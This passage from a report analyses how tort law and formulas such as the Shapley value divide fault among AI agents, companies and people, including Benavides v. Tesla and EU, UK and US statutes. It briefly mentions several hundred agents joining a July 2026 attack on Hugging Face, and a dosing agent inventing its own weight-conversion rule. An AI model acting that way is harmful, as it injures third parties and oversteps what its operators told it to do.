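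On this view, the dosing agent is responsible for accepting a weight without a unit, and the dispensing agent for accepting the dose. Beyond these two agents, Burgess gives the agent that coordinates a service ultimate responsibility for protecting its users, the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user final responsibility for using the service at all. He concludes that a system of many agents may have "no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility", because the parties may not share a single set of rules from which to derive one.

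The Downstream Principle is a poor guide to negligence. A parent who gives a child the prescribed dose has no practical way to check it and may assume that others took care, just as a careful driver may. Burgess partly allows for this by accepting that proof of negligent policies could change how blame is divided.

His conclusion about the chain is more convincing, but it undermines tort law less than it might seem to. Comparative negligence can hold both the software company and the pharmacy responsible even if the chain has no end. The lack of a unique end is a problem mainly for the last clear chance doctrine and for benchmarks that accept only one party at fault.

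### Treating the group as a firm

Another response is to hold the group responsible as a whole. Burgess compares the difficulty to that of assigning responsibility within a corporation, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that groups of agents can act as coherent entities, much as people do in corporations. They also mention the "problem of many hands", in which so many participants contribute to an outcome that holding any one of them accountable is hard. The law eases that problem by letting a victim sue a company, often without identifying the employee who made the mistake.

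This works well for a team of agents with one deployer, which can answer for all of them. It is harder to apply to the clinic, the software company and the pharmacy, whose agents may have cooperated for only a few seconds. Unlike a firm, their group has no known members, no assets and no address for legal claims.

Someone would have to create them. The operator of a prescription network could, for example, require every company to pay into an insurance fund before its agents connect. The fund would compensate the child's family promptly and then use the logs to recover the money from the companies at fault.

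Without that recovery, the fund would weaken each company's reason to be careful. If 1,000 companies shared a $300,000 loss equally, a company whose agent ignored overdose alerts would pay $300, the same as a company whose agent never ignored one. Treating the group as a firm can let the victim collect without waiting for an investigation, but the companies still have to trace the error and use what they find to set each company's percentage of the loss.

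## Formulas for dividing responsibility

Once an investigator has established what each party did and what would have happened if it had acted differently, someone has to turn those facts into percentages of responsibility. Juries do this by judgment. Economists and computer scientists have proposed formulas for it, some for courts and others for engineers who want to know which machine to fix.

### When either cause would have been enough

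The formulas start from the but-for test, the usual test for cause in fact, which fails when the causes were more than sufficient to produce the harm. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the standard example, which the third Restatement of Torts also uses. Two campers each leave a fire burning, the fires merge, and they destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Removing just one of the fires would not have saved the lodge, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

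In another Restatement example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the same moment and destroy it. Any two of them would have been enough but one would not, so no single person's act was necessary or sufficient. Software can easily produce similar cases. If two copies of an agent each send the same confidential file to the same stranger, the stranger would have received it even if only one copy had made the mistake.

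The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed counting an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome (NESS). Any two of the three people leaning on the car form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set, so all three are causes. The Restatement likewise treats both fires as causes. These tests identify the causes but don't measure how much each contributed.

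### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn causation into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Each of the two fires has a degree of 1/2, because one fire would have to go out before the other mattered.

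These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not fault shares. In the red-light crash, where either driver could have prevented the harm, both drivers have a degree of 1, for a total of 2. The three people leaning on the car each have a degree of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Dividing each degree by the total gives equal shares in both cases, which a jury could have reached without a formula.

The result also depends on how much detail the analyst includes and which hypothetical scenarios the analyst allows, so two experts who agree on every fact could report different numbers. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. But that calculation relies on a scenario in which Billy throws alone and misses,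 although his aim is perfect. If the analyst rules this scenario out, Suzy's degree falls back to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects has zero blame if it is calculated from the doctor's own beliefs, but high blame if it is calculated from the beliefs a competent doctor would have held. The second calculation is closer to negligence, but the formula doesn't determine what a competent doctor would have known.

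### What avoiding the harm would have cost

Neither measure considers how hard it would have been to act differently. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner added this in 2018 with a measure of blameworthiness, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate in a slightly simpler form:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

δ is how much an alternative action would have lowered the probability of the harm. The extra cost is how much more that alternative would have cost than what the party actually did. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a smaller N makes cost count for more. The party's score is the highest that any alternative gives.

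Suppose a driver faces a 90% chance of a crash, and N is 100. Braking would cost 8 and lower the chance to 10%, which gives 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Driving into a ditch would rule out the crash but cost 80, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The driver's score is the higher of the two, 0.74. If braking had been impossible, the score would be 0.18.

This formula resembles Learned Hand's, but it has no threshold and leaves out the size of the loss. If the $100 risk in Schwartz's example is a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and N is 1,000, skipping the $60 precaution scores 0.094 and skipping the $130 one scores 0.087, although only the first omission is negligent. A court would have to add its own cutoff between the two scores.

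Friedenberg and Halpern extended the blameworthiness measure to groups because it gives strange results when many parties contribute. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects that at least ten others will, so his own restraint would change almost nothing and his blameworthiness is close to zero. The extended measure depends on what the group could have achieved by coordinating and how hard that would have been. The group is highly blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines, but not if each speaks a different language.

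Several hundred agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little. But they shared a message board where they could have agreed to stop, so their blameworthiness as a group would be high.

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. In one example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. The amount of blame depends on what each member believed. One member thought that lobbying could win over colleagues and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. Given those beliefs, the group's blame is 0.39 and hers is 0.07. If she had put the cost at only 500, her blame would be 0.12. If she had instead thought lobbying less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.32, but hers would rise slightly because her own vote would matter more.

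### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953. To apply it to an accident, assume at first that everyone acts properly. Then switch the parties, one at a time, to what they actually did, and note how much harm each switch adds. A party's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order:

share of i = sum over all groups S that include i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

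Here v(S) is the harm that would have occurred if only the members of S had misbehaved, s is the number of parties in S, and n is the total number of parties.

In the red-light crash, whichever driver switches first adds nothing and the second adds the whole loss, so each gets 50%. With the two fires, the first fire adds the whole loss and the second adds nothing, so each also gets 50%.

| Case | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
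|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light crash, both acts needed | Both are causes | 1 each | 50% each |
| Two fires, either enough | Neither is a cause | 1/2 each | 50% each |
| Three people lean on a car, any two enough | Nobody is a cause | 1/2 each | 33.3% each |

The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only formula with all three of these properties. The shares add up to the total, so the victim recovers the loss exactly once. Parties who contribute equally to every group pay equally. A party's share never falls when its contributions stay the same or rise. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the value to companies that fixed prices together, measuring each company's contribution by its ability to influence prices.

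The second property is the hardest to defend in a negligence case, because it makes each party pay half whenever the harm required both of their acts, even if one ran a red light at twice the speed limit and the other glanced at a phone for a second.

### Three companies and a growing loss

The Shapley value is more informative when a loss grows in stages. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) models such losses as a game, and *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) compares that model with American and English law.

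Suppose company A's agent publishes a customer's account details by mistake, which costs the customer $30,000. Company B's agent copies the details into a public directory, adding $30,000. Company C's agent accepts an order based on the directory without checking who placed it, adding $40,000. Each stage needed all the earlier ones. The six possible orders give these contributions, in thousands of dollars:

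| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 58.33 | 28.33 | 13.33 |

In the second row, C adds nothing because B has not yet made the directory, and B then completes the remaining 70.

A quicker way to get the same result is to have A alone pay the first 30, A and B split the next 30 equally, and all three split the last 40 equally. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, explains why this works in general. Any such game breaks down into amounts that belong to particular groups, and the Shapley value divides each amount equally within its group.

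A court doesn't have to divide the damages equally. Ferey and Dehez treat an award as acceptable if every party, and every group of parties, pays for at least the harm it would have caused alone and at most the harm it added. In the example, A must pay between 30 and 100, B between 0 and 70, and C between 0 and 40. Within those limits, a judge can give each party a weight for its degree of fault. If the weights for A, B and C are 20, 20 and 60, A and B still split the second stage equally, but C pays 24 of the last 40.

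An English court did almost exactly this in *Webb v. Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs. Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the hospital trust bore the other 75%. If the court had applied 25% and 75% to the whole loss, the trust would have paid £124,465, more than the harm it had helped cause. To avoid this problem, the Restatement recommends the same two steps, dividing the loss by causation where possible and then dividing each part by responsibility.

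Ferey and Dehez show that every acceptable award in such a case corresponds to some set of weights. A judge can therefore use the model to identify an award that makes someone pay for harm they didn't cause, but not to choose between 25/75 and 50/50. That choice still depends on the judge's view of how serious each fault was.

### Charging the last party for what it could prevent

Under a last-clear-chance rule, C would pay the full $40,000, because C could still have prevented that loss after everyone else had acted. C would not pay for the first $60,000, which the customer had already lost. If the rule applied separately to each stage of the loss, each company would pay for its own stage.

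| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 58.33 | 28.33 | 13.33 | 100 |
| Weights of 20, 20 and 60 | 53 | 23 | 24 | 100 |
| Last clear chance at each stage | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| All the harm each could have prevented | 100 | 70 | 40 | 210 |

In this case, last clear chance arguably lets A and B off too lightly, because the last $40,000 also depended on their mistakes. It doesn't charge C for harm C didn't cause, since the third row is within the limits for an acceptable award.

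One advantage of the rule is that it gives C a stronger reason to check orders. If a check costs $20,000, it is worth making to prevent a $40,000 loss. But under the Shapley value, C would owe only $13,333 for skipping the check, so C would save money by skipping it. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this kind of conflict. To give everyone the right incentive, each party might have to face all the harm it could have prevented, as in the last row, and the total would then exceed the victim's loss. Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing the acceptable award with the best incentives.

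### Three simulated crashes

To use any of these formulas after a crash, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened in each combination of good and bad conduct. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates this for vehicles. Its software divides the road into squares the size of a vehicle and the seconds before the crash into steps. At each step, it lets some of the vehicles switch to the safest available move while the others do what they did in the actual crash. From the next step on, all the vehicles drive as safely as possible. The software calculates the chance of a crash in each case, adds up these chances over all the steps, and uses the Shapley value to divide the result among the vehicles.

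The researchers recreated three types of crash from a catalog by the US road safety regulator.

| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while a second car drives alongside | First car 1, second car 0 |
| A car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle; an SUV is in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 |
| An SUV leaving a gas station merges into a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 |

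For the second crash, Niu and colleagues' measure assigns the car and the motorcycle equal responsibility because either could have avoided the collision by stopping. A court would probably start with the fact that one of them was making a U-turn across the other's path. Niu and colleagues say that their measure leaves out law and convention.

The zeros also depend on the setup. The truck's share is 0 because its only option in the model is to stay in its lane at the same speed. If it could also brake in time, its share could be above 0. The pedestrian has no share because the calculation covers only vehicles, so the first car's share would be 1 even if the pedestrian had stepped into the road carelessly.

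The method assumes that everyone drives safely after each step, and in these simulations every move succeeds with certainty, so the only step that can affect the shares is the one at which the crash became unavoidable. Earlier steps don't matter because safe driving would still have prevented the crash, and later ones don't because nothing could. In *Davies v. Mann*, the wagon driver would get a share of 1 and the donkey's owner would get none, because the driver could still have slowed after the donkey was left on the highway. A method built on the Shapley value, which ignores the order of events, therefore gives the same result as the last clear chance rule.

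Calculating the shares also becomes slow as the number of agents grows. The calculation took up to 3 seconds for the two-vehicle crashes and 88 seconds for the three-vehicle crash, and 20 agents can form over a million groups. Niu and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut that first discards every agent that could not have reduced the danger by changing its own move alone. This brings back the weakness of the but-for test. If two agents each do enough to cause the harm, neither could have reduced the danger alone, so the shortcut discards both.

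*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, is also about how to attribute blame among agents that make a series of decisions.

### A person working with an alarm

Many accidents involve one person and one automated aid. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through one trader's unauthorized deals, after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses the case to introduce three measures of how responsible a person is for such an outcome.

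For work that a person repeats many times, they use entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is:

human share = uncertainty about the outcome once the aid's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the outcome before

If an employee always does what the aid recommends, knowing the recommendation removes all uncertainty about the employee's decision, and the human share is 0. If the employee ignores the aid, and its output doesn't help predict the employee's decisions, the share is 1. Suppose a bank's employees approve half of all payments and override the aid's recommendation one time in ten. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the human share is 47%. The share measures how unpredictable the employees' decisions are once the recommendation is known, so an employee who overrides the aid at random gets the same share as one who overrides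 it equally often to correct its mistakes.

For a single event, Douer and Meyer measure separately how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable the decision was. In their example, 20% of cases are real threats. An alarm goes off, which alone would raise the probability of a threat to 72%. What the operator sees would alone lower it to 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. This is much closer to 1% than to 72%, and by Douer and Meyer's measure of distance, the human share of the information is 79%.

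The operator ignores the alarm, and the threat turns out to be real. A correct decision has a value of 10, acting on a false alarm −10 and missing a threat −20. With an 8% probability that the threat is real, ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it −8.4. The operator's decision therefore scores 1, meaning fully reasonable, despite the bad outcome. Distinguishing reasonableness from contribution is useful in court because someone can contribute most of the information behind a bad outcome without being negligent.

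However, the measure of reasonableness has a technical flaw: its result depends on the units, because it compares expected values on an exponential scale. In the example, acting on the alarm scores practically 0, but it would score about 0.2 if the same values were in units ten times larger, so that 10 became 1.

Both measures take as given what the person knew at the time, which is a more serious problem for negligence. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at her phone and had not seen Elaine Herzberg. Given what the operator knew, doing nothing could look reasonable, but a court would blame her for not looking.

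### Causing harm and being at fault

All the measures compare what a party did with something else it could have done, and the choice of that baseline often determines the result. Suppose a careful driver enters an intersection on a green light and another driver runs the red light and hits him. If the baseline is staying at home, the crash required both drivers, so the Shapley value gives the careful driver half the responsibility. If the baseline is driving with reasonable care, his share is 0 because he already drove that way.

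Negligence law uses reasonable care as the baseline. Niu and colleagues use the safest possible move, which is stricter, so a driver who could have avoided a crash only by extraordinary caution may get a share of the responsibility. To use their method in court, an expert would have to replace the safest move with the required one, such as the proper response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

Even then, people can disagree about what the rule required. In the overdose case from the previous section, which began with a child's weight entered as "44" without a unit, the Shapley value gives very different shares depending on what each agent should have done.

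| Proper conduct | Clinic (intake) | Software company (dosing) | Pharmacy (dispensing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intake agent enters "44 lb" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| The intake agent enters "20 kg" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The intake agent enters "44 lb", and the dispensing agent has no duty to act on alerts | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The baseline harm also matters, because harm can occur even when everyone acts properly. Ferey and Dehez discuss *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), in which a boy lost his balance on a high bridge, grabbed the company's exposed wires as he fell and was electrocuted. Even if the wires had been safe, he would have fallen onto the rocks below. The court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects for life and health when he touched the wires.

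A baseline of reasonable care ensures that a careful party pays nothing, but it doesn't compare the faults of careless parties. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement of the underlying definition of causation that considers how normal each event was. This could help distinguish a U-turn from riding straight ahead. Adding weights to the Shapley value is more direct, but someone has to choose the weights. The formulas can stop a jury from charging a company for harm it didn't cause or counting the same loss twice, but the jury still has to judge whose carelessness was worse.

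### How many agents does a company have?

The formulas also need a list of parties. Friedenberg and Halpern's model, for example, takes the assignment of actions to agents as given. For software, the list is partly a design choice, since one company may use a single agent to read and pay invoices while another divides the same work between two.

Suppose company A's system and company B's system both have to fail for a $100,000 loss to occur. If each company uses one agent, the Shapley value divides the loss equally. If A uses two agents, the result depends on how those two agents' mistakes combine.

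| A's system | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Two agents, both of which had to fail | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Two agents, either of whose failures was enough | $33,333 | $66,667 |

In the second row, all three agents were necessary, so each gets a third. A's share rises because it added a second agent that could have caught the mistake, which discourages companies from adding checks. In the third row, B's agent was necessary but A's two agents were interchangeable, so B's share rises even though B did nothing different. A company could therefore reduce its share by running two copies of the same faulty agent.

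One possible fix is to give each company a fixed weight and divide it among its agents. If B's agent has a weight of 1 and A's two agents have a weight of 1/2 each, the second row returns to an equal split. But the third row gets worse, with A paying $16,667 and B $83,333. The formula gives each of A's agents less weight than B's agent in the pair they form, although either of A's agents could have completed the harm.

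Grouping the agents by company works in both cases. A court would first divide the loss among the companies, treating each company's agents as one party, and divide it further only if there was a reason. The Owen value, named after Guillermo Owen, is a two-stage version of the Shapley value for this purpose. Splitting an agent then changes the shares inside the company but not what the company pays.

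Grouping agents by company doesn't settle every case. If agents from companies A and B both run on a third company's model and fail because of the same flaw in it, the model's developer may count as a separate party, which would change the other parties' shares. A company could also put each of its agents in a separate subsidiary, and a court would then have to decide which subsidiaries to count as one party.

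## How courts and statutes divide fault between people and AI companies

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver, George McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed one person and seriously injured another. McGee was reaching for his phone while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was helping him drive. According to Insurance Journal, *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

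### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which combines cruise control with Autosteer, a feature that keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 while the car continued to steer itself.

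McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking.

Several chances to avoid the crash had passed by then. The times for the two distances below assume a steady 62 miles per hour.

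| Before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 s | A dashboard alert tells McGee that the cruise control will not brake |
| At least 11 s | A driver watching the road could see the junction, from 1,000 feet |
| Under 6 s | The Tahoe is within the 525 feet that the collision warning system can monitor |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot shuts itself off and displays a visual alert |

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never braked. When the last alert came, McGee had 46 meters left, but a car at that speed needs about 51 meters to stop at the braking force of the fixed-delay model in Regulation 157.

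In three months of ownership he had also collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

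No one disputed that in the last five seconds before the crash, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. The doctrine of last clear chance would therefore have cleared Tesla, but Florida abolished it in *Hoffman v. Jones*. Tesla's main argument on causation, that McGee was the sole cause, would also have cleared the company if the jury had accepted it. The jury was free instead to treat McGee's missed chance as one fault among several.

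### Three features the car did not have

Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that the car's design was defective and that Tesla failed to warn drivers properly. These were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove negligence. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to Learned Hand's comparison of costs.

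The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists the three features the plaintiffs said were missing.

| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' case | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which limits where Autopilot works | The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it worked on Card Sound Road | It was not industry custom in 2019, and McGee could have been distracted without Autopilot |
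| A camera that watches the driver | The car monitored hands on the wheel, not eyes on the road | Ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect one |
| Braking for hazards outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian | Cars would brake for phantom threats, and the car behind might hit them |

Tesla had good arguments on causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have picked up his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without using it. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that its own tests of the most advanced ones had confirmed this.

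The plaintiffs could answer that the relevant driver was McGee, who had 23 strikeouts. Cummings thought the remedy in a later Tesla recall would "probably" have kept him suspended from Autopilot that day. He might still have dropped the phone, but a driver who has to steer has less freedom to search the floor. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although he also knew it was not self-driving. The federal road safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with a high degree of control over the car.

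That evidence suggests an answer to Tesla's argument that a manufacturer cannot insure the world against reckless drivers. The plaintiffs could say that Tesla only needed to act on the drivers its own records had already identified as reckless. A carmaker in 1990 had no such records, and this is probably the largest practical difference between an AI company and the older manufacturers whose cases the law relies on.

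The percentages do not show which of these arguments the jury accepted. It could have assigned Tesla 33% of the fault mainly for the lack of geofencing, a failure that came months before the crash, or mainly for the silent collision warning in the final seconds. Other companies can therefore learn from the verdict that they may have to pay damages, but not what they should change.

### How $129 million became $243 million

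The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those on the Benavides side at $59 million. Tesla owed 33% of each.

| | Jury's valuation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million |

Florida uses several liability for most negligence and product claims, so Tesla did not have to pay McGee's 67% share, or $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Florida juries can still assign fault to someone who is absent from the trial, a rule the Florida Supreme Court established in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993). The rule gives defendants a strong reason to blame the absent person, and leaves the victim to defend someone the victim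 may also have sued.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because if McGee himself had been hurt and sued, his 67% share of the fault would bar him from recovering anything under the threshold Florida adopted in 2023. According to Marquette's commentary, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, so the same percentages would usually have produced no payment.

The other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The jury awarded them against Tesla alone, and McGee's share of fault did not reduce them. Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to the recklessness needed for manslaughter.

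Nobody knows exactly what persuaded the jury that Tesla's conduct was this bad. Marquette's commentary mentions the company's record of earlier crashes, its exaggeration of what Autopilot could do, and suggestions that it had deleted data about this crash. Tesla replied that the judge had found no bad faith over the data before the trial, and that the jury should never have heard about it. But in October 2025, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

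Tesla's better argument concerns the law. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues in a brief that the facts were materially the same in both cases. The group would rule out punitive damages where a manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The last condition is the weakest, because a company's share of fault doesn't measure how serious the harm was, how bad the company's conduct was, or what it knew.

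Even if punitive damages are available, the amount may depend on McGee's percentage of fault. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla calculates that cap using only the compensation it has to pay.

| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive award | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| None, as the jury decided | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's own share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
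| Equal to Tesla's own share, which Tesla says the Constitution requires | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, and the award would stand. Under Tesla's reading, the more reckless a company's customers are, the less a court can punish the company. That may be fair when the company could not have foreseen the recklessness, but it is harder to accept when the company is accused of failing to guard against it.

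Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole award in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also argued that a pre-trial agreement applied the three-to-one cap. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to apply the cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

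Tesla's supporters warn that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to leave out safety features, since a car without Autopilot can't be faulted for a defect in it. The concern is reasonable for features that save lives overall, but it is weaker here because two of the plaintiffs' three proposals would have kept Autopilot on highways for attentive drivers. A Florida bill to limit the liability of driving-system makers died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

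### Who pays first in Europe and Britain

The bystanders would have been better off under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that supplied a defective component, such as a model built into someone else's agent, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

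Articles 12 and 13 cover damage with more than one cause. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and national law decides what they can claim from one another. If a third party's conduct also contributed to the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. If the victim's own fault contributed, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

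A European court that found the Model S defective and valued the losses in the same way would therefore have made Tesla liable for the entire $129 million and left it to seek McGee's share from him. The 1985 directive had the same basic rule. The new directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million in punitive damages.

Under the new rules, a court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. These rules partly solve the problem of the software company that withholds its agent's log, but a company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose.

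The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the factory whose purchasing agent pays a false $40,000 invoice could not use it to recover the money. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI and negligence, so claims for financial loss depend on contracts and on the laws of the 27 member states.

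In Britain, by contrast, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of an automated vehicle pay the victim directly if the vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer, much as the insurance fund for a prescription network would. If the victim was careless, the court reduces the payment under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident happened only because that person negligently let it drive itself.

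Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can count as self-driving only if the government has authorized it, and each authorized vehicle must have a named entity, such as a company, that is answerable for how it drives. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat, or "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. The immunity ends if that person ignores a request to take over until the time allowed runs out.

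These protections would not have helped anyone in the Card Sound Road crash. The British Acts protect human supervisors only when the system is good enough that it does not need supervising all the time. Autopilot required constant supervision, so a car using it would not count as driving itself, and McGee would be an ordinary driver. One provision of the 2024 Act does address McGee's situation, by making it an offense to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

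### What California and Colorado have settled

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law preserves other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

AB 316 would not have changed *Benavides*, because Tesla blamed the driver, not the car. The law has the most effect when an agent does something nobody told it to do. If the dosing agent in the overdose case invents a rule for converting weights, the software company can't defend itself by pointing out that no employee wrote the rule. But the family still has to prove a defect or a careless decision, because the law removes a defense without creating a new claim. The company may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the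 rule, which in practice is often a more carefully worded version of the argument that no employee wrote it.

Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers. This is consistent with the state's general tort statute, which already limits most defendants' liability to their own percentage of the loss. It also fits the facts better than a rule that always holds only one of the two companies liable, because a model's flaw often does no harm until a deployer gives the model the wrong tools. But dividing fault is riskier for victims, because each additional party with its own share may turn out to be insolvent or abroad.

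These laws affect which parties may be listed and what each may argue, but the jury still has to choose each party's percentage of fault.

### Taking on an employee's share

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a jury assigns 60% of the fault for a crash to a delivery driver and 40% to the other motorist, the driver's employer owes the motorist 60% of the loss. The driver and the employer count as one party with one share because the employer is liable only for the driver's fault. If the employer was also careless in hiring the driver, that is a separate fault.

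An employer's liability for an employee's acts is limited to the scope of the job. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge held that a master is liable for a servant who makes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one "going on a frolic of his own". American courts still call such a departure a "frolic".

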